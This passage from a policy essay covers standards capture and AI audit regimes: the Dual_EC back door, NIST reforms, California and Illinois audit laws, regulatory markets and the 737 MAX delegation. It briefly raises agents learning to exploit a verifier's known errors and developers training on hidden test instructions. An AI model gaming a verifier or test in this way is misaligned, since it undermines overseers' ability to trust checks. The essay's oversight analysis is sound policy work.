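Experts with a stake in a standard influence almost every technical committee, and they often improve the result. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones, has done both good and harm this way. When it advised on the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s, it made changes to the cipher's internal tables that cryptographers later concluded protected against an attack public researchers had not yet discovered. But the NSA also argued for keys of 56 bits instead of 64, which left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, knew of no technical reason for the shorter key.

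Felten made that point in a report attached to the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). Under the committee's rule, NIST may ask the NSA for advice but must be able to assess it and reject it when necessary. This is a good test for capture in general, because a body that can't assess and reject advice has handed over its decision, even if all the advice so far has been good.

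Outsiders can rarely watch a committee decide, so they have to look for signs:

- who sits on the committee, and who employs them
- who pays for the drafting and the meetings
- whether the body publishes objections along with its answers
- whether anyone outside the committee can appeal, and to whom

### How a suspected back door became a standard

Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys. A pseudorandom generator stretches a little true randomness into a long series of numbers, and an attacker who can predict the series can usually work out the keys. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace in *Dual EC* how one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, became an official standard. They are critics of the NSA, but much of their account comes from emails and drafts that are now public.

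The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. To produce output, it computes the point sQ and releases most of the bits of that point's x-coordinate. It then computes sP and uses that point's x-coordinate as the next secret number. Nobody knows a practical way to work out s from sQ. But someone who chose the points so that P = dQ, and kept the number d, can take one output, recover sQ after at most 65,536 guesses at the missing bits, and multiply it by d. Because d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, this reveals the next secret number and every output after it. Someone who sees only P and Q can't tell whether anybody has d.

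The NSA supplied the Dual_EC generator and its points to X9, a committee that writes standards for the US financial industry. NIST was developing its own document at the same time, with nearly the same text. In 2003 an ISO committee had a draft without Dual_EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries approved it. The United States objected to the whole draft and attached a 153-page replacement that included the generator. Two years later, ISO published a standard that included Dual_EC.

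In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked a colleague on the project, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for a random private key. Anyone who kept that private key could calculate d. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected another way to generate Q, which he was not allowed to discuss publicly. In 2005 the X9 group learned of the possible back door. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way. It also wanted devices that already used them to qualify for validation, the official confirmation that a product meets NIST's standards.

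NIST released its draft in December 2005 and allowed six and a half weeks for comments. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent NIST a paper showing that the generator's output was biased. Two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his attack in May and concluded that the generator was insecure. Discarding more bits from each output would have dealt with the bias and, as people realised later, closed the back door too. Felten reports that the NSA said this fix was unnecessary and that NIST accepted this.

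NIST published the standard in June 2006 with the generator unchanged. An appendix explained how users could generate their own points but advised against it, and NIST would not validate products that used them.

The possible back door became widely known in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described it at a conference. In November the security writer Bruce Schneier told readers of *Wired* not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST replied that it was not withdrawing the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

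### What the 2013 disclosures changed

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported that classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to influence standards and put weaknesses into commercial encryption. The *New York Times* wrote that the memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw in Dual_EC.

Within days, NIST (2013) issued a bulletin strongly recommending that people stop using the Dual_EC generator, and reopened the standard for 60 days of comment. NIST (2014) removed the generator from the draft the following April, citing both its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. It allowed no transition period, according to NIST's page on the history of the standard, and told users to switch to one of the three other approved generators. NIST (2015) announced the final version, which omits Dual_EC.

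By then more than 50 validated products included the generator, although many may never have used it. The generator was the default in BSAFE, a software library from RSA Security. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA 10 million dollars to make it the default.

The 2013 leaks gave people a reason to think that the NSA had wanted a back door, but the mathematics had not changed since 2007, and NIST could have acted on it without knowing the NSA's motives. A NIST staff member told the reviewers that NIST had asked whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one. Bernstein and colleagues note that d is not publicly known, so there is still no mathematical proof that anybody has it. Felten considers a deliberate back door highly likely. Whether or not there was one, NIST could have removed the doubt with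 little effort by generating new points in a public ceremony.

A body that approves tests for AI agents could easily make the same mistake. Suppose one developer supplies the hidden instructions for a standard test. The body might decide that the developer is honest and would never train its own agent on them. It would do better to ask whether the developer could train on them and, if so, have someone else write new instructions.

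A bad standard also does more damage when the approval scheme rejects products that improve on it, as NIST's did here. Federal agencies have to follow NIST's standards, so companies that sell to them want validation. A company that generated its own points would have made its product safer, but could not have had it validated.

### What the outside review recommended

NIST asked its Visiting Committee, a group of outside advisers, to review how it develops cryptographic standards. The committee appointed seven experts from Google, Microsoft, Visa, three universities and the American National Standards Institute. Each wrote a separate report, because US law on advisory committees did not let the panel issue a joint one. The review was not fully independent, since NIST's staff helped to set up the panel. It was also incomplete, because nobody from the NSA attended the main meeting and the agency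 was still deciding which of its communications with NIST the panel could see. But the reviewers found NIST open about its mistakes, and they criticised it plainly.

Felten singles out two causes. NIST adopted too much of X9's text without reassessing it, although committees like X9 often accept a proposal that one determined member wants and nobody else minds. NIST also had no expert on elliptic curves. In one internal draft, Kelsey wrote that he had reached the limit of his competence and asked for help from people including "the NSA guys".

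The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions, involve outside researchers more and hold open competitions for new algorithms where appropriate. It also asked NIST's managers to review the legal requirement to consult the NSA and to request changes if it limited NIST's independence.

In its reply, NIST (2015) announced a review of its agreement with the NSA and another $6 million for work related to cryptography. It promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented publication. It also planned an appeals process, but only for complaints that NIST had not followed its procedures. Under that rule, Gjøsteen could perhaps have complained in 2006 that NIST had not answered him. NIST could then have replied that the NSA saw no need for a fix, and kept the generator.

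### What the ordinary checks can catch

Most standards bodies have some formal protection against capture, but each one detects a different kind of failure:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open comment | Errors that outsiders can find | Good objections that the body ignores |
| Balance rules | One group outvoting the rest | One member whom nobody else is able to contradict |
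| Appeals | Skipped steps and unanswered objections | A bad decision made by the correct procedure |
| WTO principles | A closed group that presents its text as an international standard | A flaw that an open committee accepts |
| Court review | A standard that conflicts with the law | A technical flaw that nobody brings to court |

Open comment worked in the Dual_EC case in that outsiders found the bias and reported it. Free access to standards is important for this kind of review, but the X9 and ISO versions cost money, and Kelsey later said public review of ANSI standards was "not very public". Felten therefore wanted NIST to stop relying on documents that people have to buy.

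Balance rules sort members into groups, such as producers, users and people with a general interest, and are meant to prevent any group from dominating. ANSI requires balance on the committees it accredits, including X9. But the NSA didn't need a majority on X9, because the other members trusted its expertise.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. They have some force because WTO members must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. A country that objects to a standard can argue that the body behind it was not open to all members. In a 2012 dispute over labels for dolphin-safe tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat a standard as international because countries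 could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. The principles would have been little help against Dual_EC, since ISO was open and the other countries could have voted against the American text.

Courts get involved when a standard has legal effects. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard formed part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that their publishers were selling. These rulings could help someone who wants to read or dispute a standard under the AI Act. But courts can act only after somebody sues, and judges are reluctant to replace a committee's technical judgement with their own.

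### Who takes part in AI standards committees

Official membership lists are a poor guide to who writes AI standards. ISO lists the countries that take part in SC 42, its AI committee, but not the individual experts or their employers. A company with offices in six countries could have an employee on each country's national committee, and the list would show only the six countries. NIST has published no records of its AI consortium's meetings, so outsiders can't tell which members do the work.

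Even complete lists would not show how much influence each participant had. ISO's committee on random numbers received more than 150 comments on its 2003 draft. Most were minor, and the one that mattered came from a single country. NIST provided the editor for the relevant part of the X9 standard, but the editor's job was to include what the group wanted. NIST's own version named two authors, both from NIST, and did not mention that Dual_EC came from the NSA. NIST told the reviewers that it now requires such contributions to be acknowledged.

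A committee on AI agents could fairly easily publish more useful information: each expert's employer, who paid for the expert's time, who proposed each requirement, and how many of each group's comments the committee accepted. If large developers made 60% of the comments and 95% of the accepted ones, outsiders would have a reason to read the rejected comments, though the gap could have an innocent explanation, such as better-written comments.

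### Whether industry must write the standards

Many people in the industry believe that only the companies that build AI agents can write good standards for them. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A good standard requires detailed knowledge of how agents work and fail.
2. The companies that build agents have most of this knowledge.
3. It will get into the standard only if those companies write the text.
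4. Their interests are close enough to everyone else's for the text to be good.
5. Therefore industry must write the standards.

Standard setters need technical expertise, and NIST's lack of an expert on elliptic curves shows what can happen without it. But they also need what people affected by agents know. A small seller knows what it costs when an agent orders 200 chairs and cancels after they have shipped, while the agent's developer may never hear about it.

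The second premise is true of model weights, internal logs and unpublished incidents. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the leading developers hold most of the privileged information that evaluators need, so they largely control what gets tested and what the public learns. This is partly because companies choose what to disclose, and a law could change that. Companies also don't always share what they know. Bernstein and colleagues report that two people at Certicom, a cryptography company, had discovered the Dual_EC back door by January 2005 but apparently didn't tell the committee. The company applied for related patents instead. Ferguson, who also worked in industry, did report the back door, and academics found the bias without any inside information.

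The third premise is the weakest. Companies can give evidence, propose text and explain why a requirement won't work while other people make the decision. The deciding body then needs staff who can tell good advice from bad, which costs money. NIST's extra $6 million was partly for this.

The fourth premise holds for only some problems. Developers lose customers if their agents keep sending money to fraudsters, so they have good reason to want a strict test for that. They have less reason to care about losses that fall on strangers, such as the seller with the chairs. Large developers may even benefit from expensive requirements that small competitors can't meet.

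Small firms also find it harder to take part. If one engineer spends a day a week on a committee, a company with five employees gives up 4% of its working time, compared with 0.004% for a company with 5,000. Public funding for travel and time would help, as would shorter meetings and free drafts. Affected groups face the same problem and often have no engineer to send.

The argument therefore supports giving industry a large role in drafting standards, but not the final decision. It is strongest for questions such as how an agent should format a signed permission, where a mistake mostly creates extra work for engineers. It is much weaker for pass marks, which determine how much risk other people bear. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, in which 56% of Americans said they would entrust AI guardrails to independent experts. This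 suggests that people want experts who have no stake in the outcome, although Fathom has an interest in that finding.

### When the verifier can block an action

Accountability matters even more when a verifier is software that can stop an agent from acting. A company can argue with an auditor before anything happens, but an automatic check may refuse a payment in less than a second. Ghoroghi gives the example of an imaginary office building where a verifier must approve every command before it reaches the equipment.

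On a hot afternoon, the electricity grid's agent asks the building to use 120 kilowatts less for two hours. The building's agent proposes to make the water that cools the offices three degrees warmer. The verifier predicts that the warmest rooms will reach 27.5°C, with a margin of error of one degree. They could therefore reach 28.5°C, which is above the building's fixed limit of 28°C, so the verifier rejects the proposal within four seconds and gives its reasons. The building's agent then proposes a two-degree rise, with some extra cooling beforehand. The prediction is now 26.9°C, or 27.9°C with the margin, and the verifier accepts.

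Besides publishing this margin of error, the verifier's owner would have to record every decision, along with the model version used and when it was last calibrated. An agent's owner who thinks a refusal was wrong could appeal to an independent human panel, which would use the calibration record as evidence. If the verifier was at fault, the agent's owner would be compensated. These are proposals for research, and nobody has tested the complete system in a real building.

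The margin of error needs as much scrutiny as the limit itself. With a written limit of 28°C and a margin of one degree, the verifier rejects any plan it predicts will exceed 27°C. Increasing the margin to two degrees would lower that threshold to 26°C, and the verifier would reject the second plan too, even though the written limit had not changed. Whoever approves the margin is therefore setting the standard, and should have to answer objections to it. Publishing the margin carries risks, because agents may learn to exploit the verifier's known errors.

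An appeal may also come too late to change the outcome. The building in Ghoroghi's example has 60 seconds to accept the grid's request, and no human panel could hear a case in that time. Similarly, if a bank automatically blocked a purchasing agent's payment for goods in a sale ending at midnight, the sale would be over before a panel heard the appeal. The company could still recover its loss afterwards, and the bank could correct the fault before it blocked anyone else.

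Ghoroghi calls the 28°C limit a political choice, since no law of physics determines how hot an office may get. The limit protects people who take no part in the negotiation, including those especially vulnerable to heat. An agent may negotiate for tenants who didn't choose it, so Ghoroghi wants the rules to include ways for them to consent, object and leave.

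## Who may carry out the checks

Even when a committee has written a good test for purchasing agents, someone has to run it, and the bank has to decide whose results to believe. A government can let anyone carry out checks. It can require checkers to register, so the bank knows who they are and where to complain about them. Or it can accept results only from organisations it has designated, meaning those it has assessed and found fit for the work.

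### What each rule keeps out

Most of the best-known audits of algorithms took place without anyone's permission. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives two examples. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that its photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, which Twitter later confirmed. Neither company chose who examined its product, so neither could select a lenient examiner.

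If anyone may audit, a bank can't easily tell a careful auditor from a careless one. When the company behind COMPAS disputed ProPublica's method, no authority existed to settle the argument. An auditor who does bad work can also carry on under a new name.

Registration addresses the problem of checkers taking a new name, as long as the authority checks who is applying. It does little about bad work until somebody complains. Designation is meant to keep out incompetent checkers from the start. Some laws allow only designated bodies to do the checks, as the EU does with the "notified bodies" that assess many medical devices.

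Giving designated bodies a monopoly on audits can create a queue. Suppose 100 companies each need a yearly audit that occupies a team for ten weeks. One team can do about five audits a year, so the companies need 20 teams. If the designated bodies have only eight teams, 60 companies will miss their deadline, and the government will have to postpone the deadline or designate weaker checkers.

### California's register of auditors

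California has chosen to require registration for some AI audits and also to offer voluntary designation. From 1 January 2029, the registration law, AB 1405, bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that checks, on a bank's behalf, whether a purchasing agent obeys hidden instructions would need to register only if a state law required the audited company to have controls against such instructions. Journalists who study a program's outputs probably wouldn't need to register. An outside firm would need to register if it assessed whether an AI developer has the controls it needs to comply with SB 53, California's 2025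 law on the most advanced models.

To register, an auditor pays a yearly fee and gives its name, contact details, a description of its services and a list of the laws under which it audits. It must list any accreditations but doesn't need to have any. It also submits a standard operating procedure, which refers to the standards it applies and describes the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. An earlier version of the bill required documents substantiating those claims and enough detail for an outsider to assess whether the audits followed recognised standards. The enacted law requires less and lets auditors black out trade secrets.

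The rules on independence are more demanding:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such an interest.
- It may not audit a system or control that it materially helped to design, build or run.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a position with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
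- The people conducting the audit may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on it.

The last rule was stricter in the 2025 version, under which an auditor had to wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company. Under the enacted version, an auditor could start work there within days of signing the report, provided the two sides didn't discuss the job until the audit was over.

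The audit report must cover the scope and results, ways to fix each deficiency where appropriate, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. A bank would find this part especially useful, because an auditor who saw only a model's outputs would have to say so if internal evidence mattered to the audit. However, the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require either to publish it, so the bank would have to ask the company for a copy.

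AB 1405 leaves the choice of method largely to the auditor. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but very few such standards exist for the behaviour of AI agents.

Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not stop their employees from doing so or punish them for it. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants count as meeting the law's independence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Those standards include a duty of competence, but the board probably has little experience judging whether someone can test an AI agent.

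The register could be expensive. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version would cost 5 to 10 million dollars a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The enacted law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover 5 million dollars, each would pay 50,000 dollars a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a university laboratory that does two audits a year might decide not to register.

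### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 creates a higher status for AI auditors, the independent verification organisation (IVO). The Government Operations Agency gives this designation to auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and identifying suitable metrics and methods. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies they propose to use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

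The agency has to write the detailed criteria. At a minimum, it must consider whether the applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system
- has enough technical staff
- manages its conflicts of interest
- stays free from the control of the companies it assesses

An IVO may accept market-rate payment from such a company, but the payment terms may not depend on the result. The agency must set up procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after an IVO misrepresents something in an audit report or has a cybersecurity lapse. Working groups will advise on standards and criteria, and must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety.

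Under this arrangement, the state assesses the firms that apply to do the checks, and those firms propose their own methods. SB 813 doesn't require the agency to establish that the methods work, so a firm with excellent engineers and a poor test for hidden instructions could become an IVO. The agency could reduce this risk through the criteria it writes, which could, for example, ask applicants to examine several agents with planted faults and report what they find.

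Designation gives IVOs few legal privileges, because SB 813 does not reserve any type of audit for them. Designated IVOs must also report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance.

If an AI system harms someone and they sue, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm suggests that courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the exact meaning is unclear. An audit could also hurt the company. For example, if the auditor had warned that a purchasing agent obeyed hidden instructions and the company did nothing, a seller who lost money could try to use the report as evidence.

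### How SB 813 changed before it passed

Successive versions of the bill gave the choice of methods first to private bodies, then to the state, and then mostly to private bodies again, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

| Version | Who designates the checkers | Who chooses the methods | Benefit to the developer in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The Attorney General, for renewable three-year terms | The private body, under a plan it submits with its application | A presumption that it took reasonable care |
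| June 2026 | A new state commission would set the criteria | The commission, by publishing minimum and advanced standards | None |
| Enacted, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | The applicant proposes them | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Under the 2025 version, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the easiest certifier. The enacted law weakens both incentives.

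The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the June 2026 version on different grounds, arguing that a seven-person commission couldn't have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It preferred established standards organisations, which can bring together thousands of specialists. It also complained that the bill didn't make clear whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, which includes public comment and court review. By late August the bill no longer included the commission or its standards. The Assembly passed the final version by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

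The final version of SB 813 avoids having seven people write standards for everything, but it leaves California without a standard of its own. Two IVOs could examine the same purchasing agent by different methods and reach different verdicts, and the bill has no rule for which one the bank should believe.

### Why neither law requires an audit

Neither law requires AI developers to be audited, and SB 813 states this explicitly. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that California had not yet required independent audits of AI, although several bills had included such a requirement at some stage. An early version of SB 53, for example, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year to assess whether they followed their own safety protocols.

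The committee found a possible explanation in a 2025 letter opposing AB 1405 from the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. The groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said auditors lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and resources. They wanted auditors to have certified credentials and face legal consequences for misconduct.

Legislators hesitate to require audits while there are few qualified auditors, but firms are reluctant to train more until audits are required. California has started with the supply of auditors. AB 1405 partly answers the trade groups, since it contains several of the protections they asked for, but auditors may not invest much if demand is only voluntary. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", which assumes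 that further laws will create the demand.

Some of the largest AI laboratories now support compulsory checks. Anthropic said in 2024 that it expected the law to require some form of third-party testing, but thought it wasn't yet obvious what would be appropriate. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory tests of models above a certain amount of computing power. A qualified third party would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He compared this to the work of the FAA and wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. Anthropic and OpenAI also publicly supported a bill in Illinois that makes audits compulsory.

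Support from companies of this size doesn't show that smaller ones could afford an audit, but the Illinois bill covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### The executive order and the November recommendations

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought forward some of the laws' deadlines. The Government Operations Agency must now publish its requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. It must set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. The order doesn't change the date from which auditors must be registered, so registration will be optional for about 13 months.

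The order also directed the agency to consult national experts about stronger measures. These included placing IVOs inside large developers' laboratories and having them verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already have to file. Another idea was a "kill switch" for advanced models, which an IVO would check regularly.

The agency responded in November with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which proposes making the voluntary system compulsory. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency that developers of the most advanced models would have to meet throughout development. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, continually assess the models with sufficient access to them, and give regulators unredacted findings. The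 state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also consider assigning evaluations to IVOs itself, so that companies no longer hired their own.

These recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators don't return to Sacramento until 7 December. Even if they pass the bill, the state will have to license IVOs before anyone has much experience of what makes a good one.

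### Who picks the checker and who picks the method

Illinois did things in the opposite order from California. Its legislature passed SB 315 in spring 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign it. Under the bill, each large developer of advanced models must hire a third party every year to audit whether it has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer publishes a summary.

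SB 315 creates the demand for audits that California's laws lack, but it relies on auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and AI has few of these. It also lets the developer write much of what the auditor checks. If a developer commits in its framework to one day of testing for hidden instructions and does it, the auditor can truthfully report that the developer complied.

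In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and standards of practice, and discipline those that broke the rules. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year to verify that they comply with the act and to assess whether their safety frameworks and governance are adequate. This is a tougher check than one of compliance alone, because an auditor could also criticise a weak framework.

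Anthropic has proposed a law that would require developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report and state any disagreement with the report's main claims. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise generally be free to publish what it liked, including concerns about the developer's behavior during the review. The developer would still choose the evaluator, although Anthropic suggests that public or pooled money could pay for the work.

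On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Nobody can enforce it in court. One critic, who sells AI audits and could profit from a stricter definition, has objected that the accord doesn't define "independent". If the critic is right, the omission is important because a company could present first-party work by a consultant it controls as an outside audit.

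| Arrangement | Must developers be audited? | Who picks the checker? | Who picks the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | The company | The auditor, following recognised standards where they exist |
| California, November recommendations | Yes, if enacted | Undecided between the company and the state | The state sets standards, and licensed IVOs turn them into tests |
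| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer | The auditor, following general auditing practice |
| Great American AI Act, draft | Yes, twice a year | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | The IVO, within federal standards of practice |
| White House accord | No | The company | No binding rule |

In most of these arrangements, the company chooses its own checker. The arrangements differ more in whether a public body first limits which checkers it can choose, and whether anyone besides the checker has a say in how the checks are done.

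### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) sets out the theory behind letting licensed private firms choose the methods. The paper is by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Hadfield was also one of the four experts who advised on California's November report, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

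Hadfield and Clark start from the problem that governments know too little about AI to write good technical rules, and change their rules too slowly. They don't want to leave companies to regulate themselves either. They would divide the work in the following way:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants.
2. Private firms develop methods for achieving that outcome and apply for a licence to regulate.
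3. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed firm, but can choose which one.
4. The government monitors whether the licensed firms achieve the outcome, and withdraws the licences of those that don't.

For purchasing agents, the outcome might be that no more than one order in 10,000 sends money to a fraudster. One licensed firm might test agents with staged attacks before they are used. A second might monitor payments as they happen, and a third might accept only agents that run behind its own payment software. Companies would choose the firm that achieved the outcome with the least cost and trouble, which would give firms a reason to invent better methods. The government wouldn't have to know in advance which method was best.

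The proposal needs outcomes that the government can measure. It could measure losses from fraudulent orders, since banks record them. Rare disasters are much harder to measure. Suppose the target is no more than one catastrophe in every 1,000 years of a developer's operation. If ten developers all just met it, one catastrophe would occur about every 100 years, and the government would learn almost nothing from a decade without one. It would have to judge the firms' methods instead, which requires the technical knowledge it was trying to do without.

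Competition can also reward lenient firms, because a company that wants an easy pass will choose the most lenient one, and that firm will grow. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice this and withdraw the firm's licence. How well the market works therefore depends on how well the government catches lenient firms.

SB 813 uses licensed private firms, as the theory proposes, but doesn't set an outcome for them to achieve. The agency will judge applicants on their staff, independence and proposed methods, and it has no target to measure them against afterwards. California's November recommendations are closer to the theory, because the state would set standards and licensed firms would work out how to test whether companies meet them. Whether this amounts to a regulatory market depends on whether the standards leave firms free to innovate. A standard such as "fewer than one order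 in 10,000 goes to a fraudster" would do so, but "the company carries out 3,000 staged attacks" would dictate the test.

### When a regulatory market improves safety

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied how the government should reward the licensed firms. They used evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviour spreads when people tend to copy whoever is doing well. In their model, AI companies choose between safe development and faster, unsafe development, while private regulators choose whether to invest in checking carefully.

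Bova and his colleagues found that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can easily fail, because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to the regulator they have. Companies cut corners under a careless regulator but behave well under a careful one, so the careful regulator catches nobody and earns no bounties.

Their alternative, which they call "vigilant incentives", is to pay a regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. A careful regulator therefore keeps its payment even if all its clients behave well.

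Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful regulator catches 90% of unsafe clients and a careless one catches 10%. Suppose also that careful checking costs an extra 20 dollars per client, and that a client is safe only if its regulator is careful.

With a bounty of 100 dollars, the careful regulator catches nobody and loses 20 dollars on each client. The careless regulator faces an unsafe client, catches it 10% of the time, and earns 10 dollars on average. Careful regulators will therefore go out of business or become careless.

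Now suppose the government pays 100 dollars per client and takes the money back if it discovers a miss. The careful regulator keeps 80 dollars after its costs. The careless one misses 90% of unsafe clients. If the government discovers half of those misses, the careless regulator keeps 55 dollars on average, so careful checking now pays better.

The result depends heavily on what share of misses the government discovers. If that share is *q*, the careless regulator keeps 100 − 90*q* dollars on average, so careful checking pays better only when *q* is above 2/9, or about 22%. If the government discovers one miss in ten, careless checking earns regulators more under either scheme. The government could discover more misses by investigating incidents, or by sending regulators some agents with planted faults.

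The incentive also weakens if clients are safe whoever checks them, because a careless regulator then saves 20 dollars and has no faults to miss. That does no harm at first, but companies may start taking less care over safety once they notice that nobody is checking carefully. Planted faults would help with this too, because careless regulators could miss them even when every real client is safe.

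Bova and his colleagues built a mathematical model rather than studying real regulators, and the model leaves out much that matters in practice, such as lobbying and personal relationships between auditors and developers. It is still a useful warning for California, where SB 813 provides no public money for good checking. An IVO earns its fees from the companies it assesses. Apart from its reputation, its main reason to be careful is the risk that the agency will discover a failure and suspend it.

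### What happened when the FAA delegated checks to Boeing

The FAA, which Amodei uses as a comparison, leaves much of its checking to the manufacturers. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case in which this went wrong. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, and Congress lets it authorise other people to do some of the work. From 2009 Boeing held a company-wide authorisation, which let it select its own employees to assess its designs for the FAA. Around 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the inspector general of the US Transportation Department.

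Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both cases that sensor gave a false reading. Boeing originally limited each activation to moving the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees, but later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The inspector general found that Boeing didn't submit certification documents to the FAA describing the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but its key certification engineers told investigators that they did not.

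Several inquiries examined the delegation. In October 2019, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. They also saw signs that Boeing's authorised employees had been under undue pressure. In September 2020, a committee of the House of Representatives concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information, including the results of a 2012 simulator test. In that test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

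Another panel, appointed by the Transportation Secretary, disagreed that delegation itself was at fault. It reported in January 2020 that the system was appropriate and effective, though it recommended improvements. Its members could point to the good safety record of American airliners over the decades in which the FAA had delegated work. The FAA would also need far more engineers to do everything itself, and would have to compete with Boeing to hire them.

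Keeping every decision inside the FAA would not have been enough either, because a regulator can still get a decision wrong if it depends on the company for the facts. The FAA itself decided what training pilots needed for the 737 MAX. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for that decision by misleading it about the change to the MCAS software. As a result, the group's report and the pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS.

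Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed the conditions:

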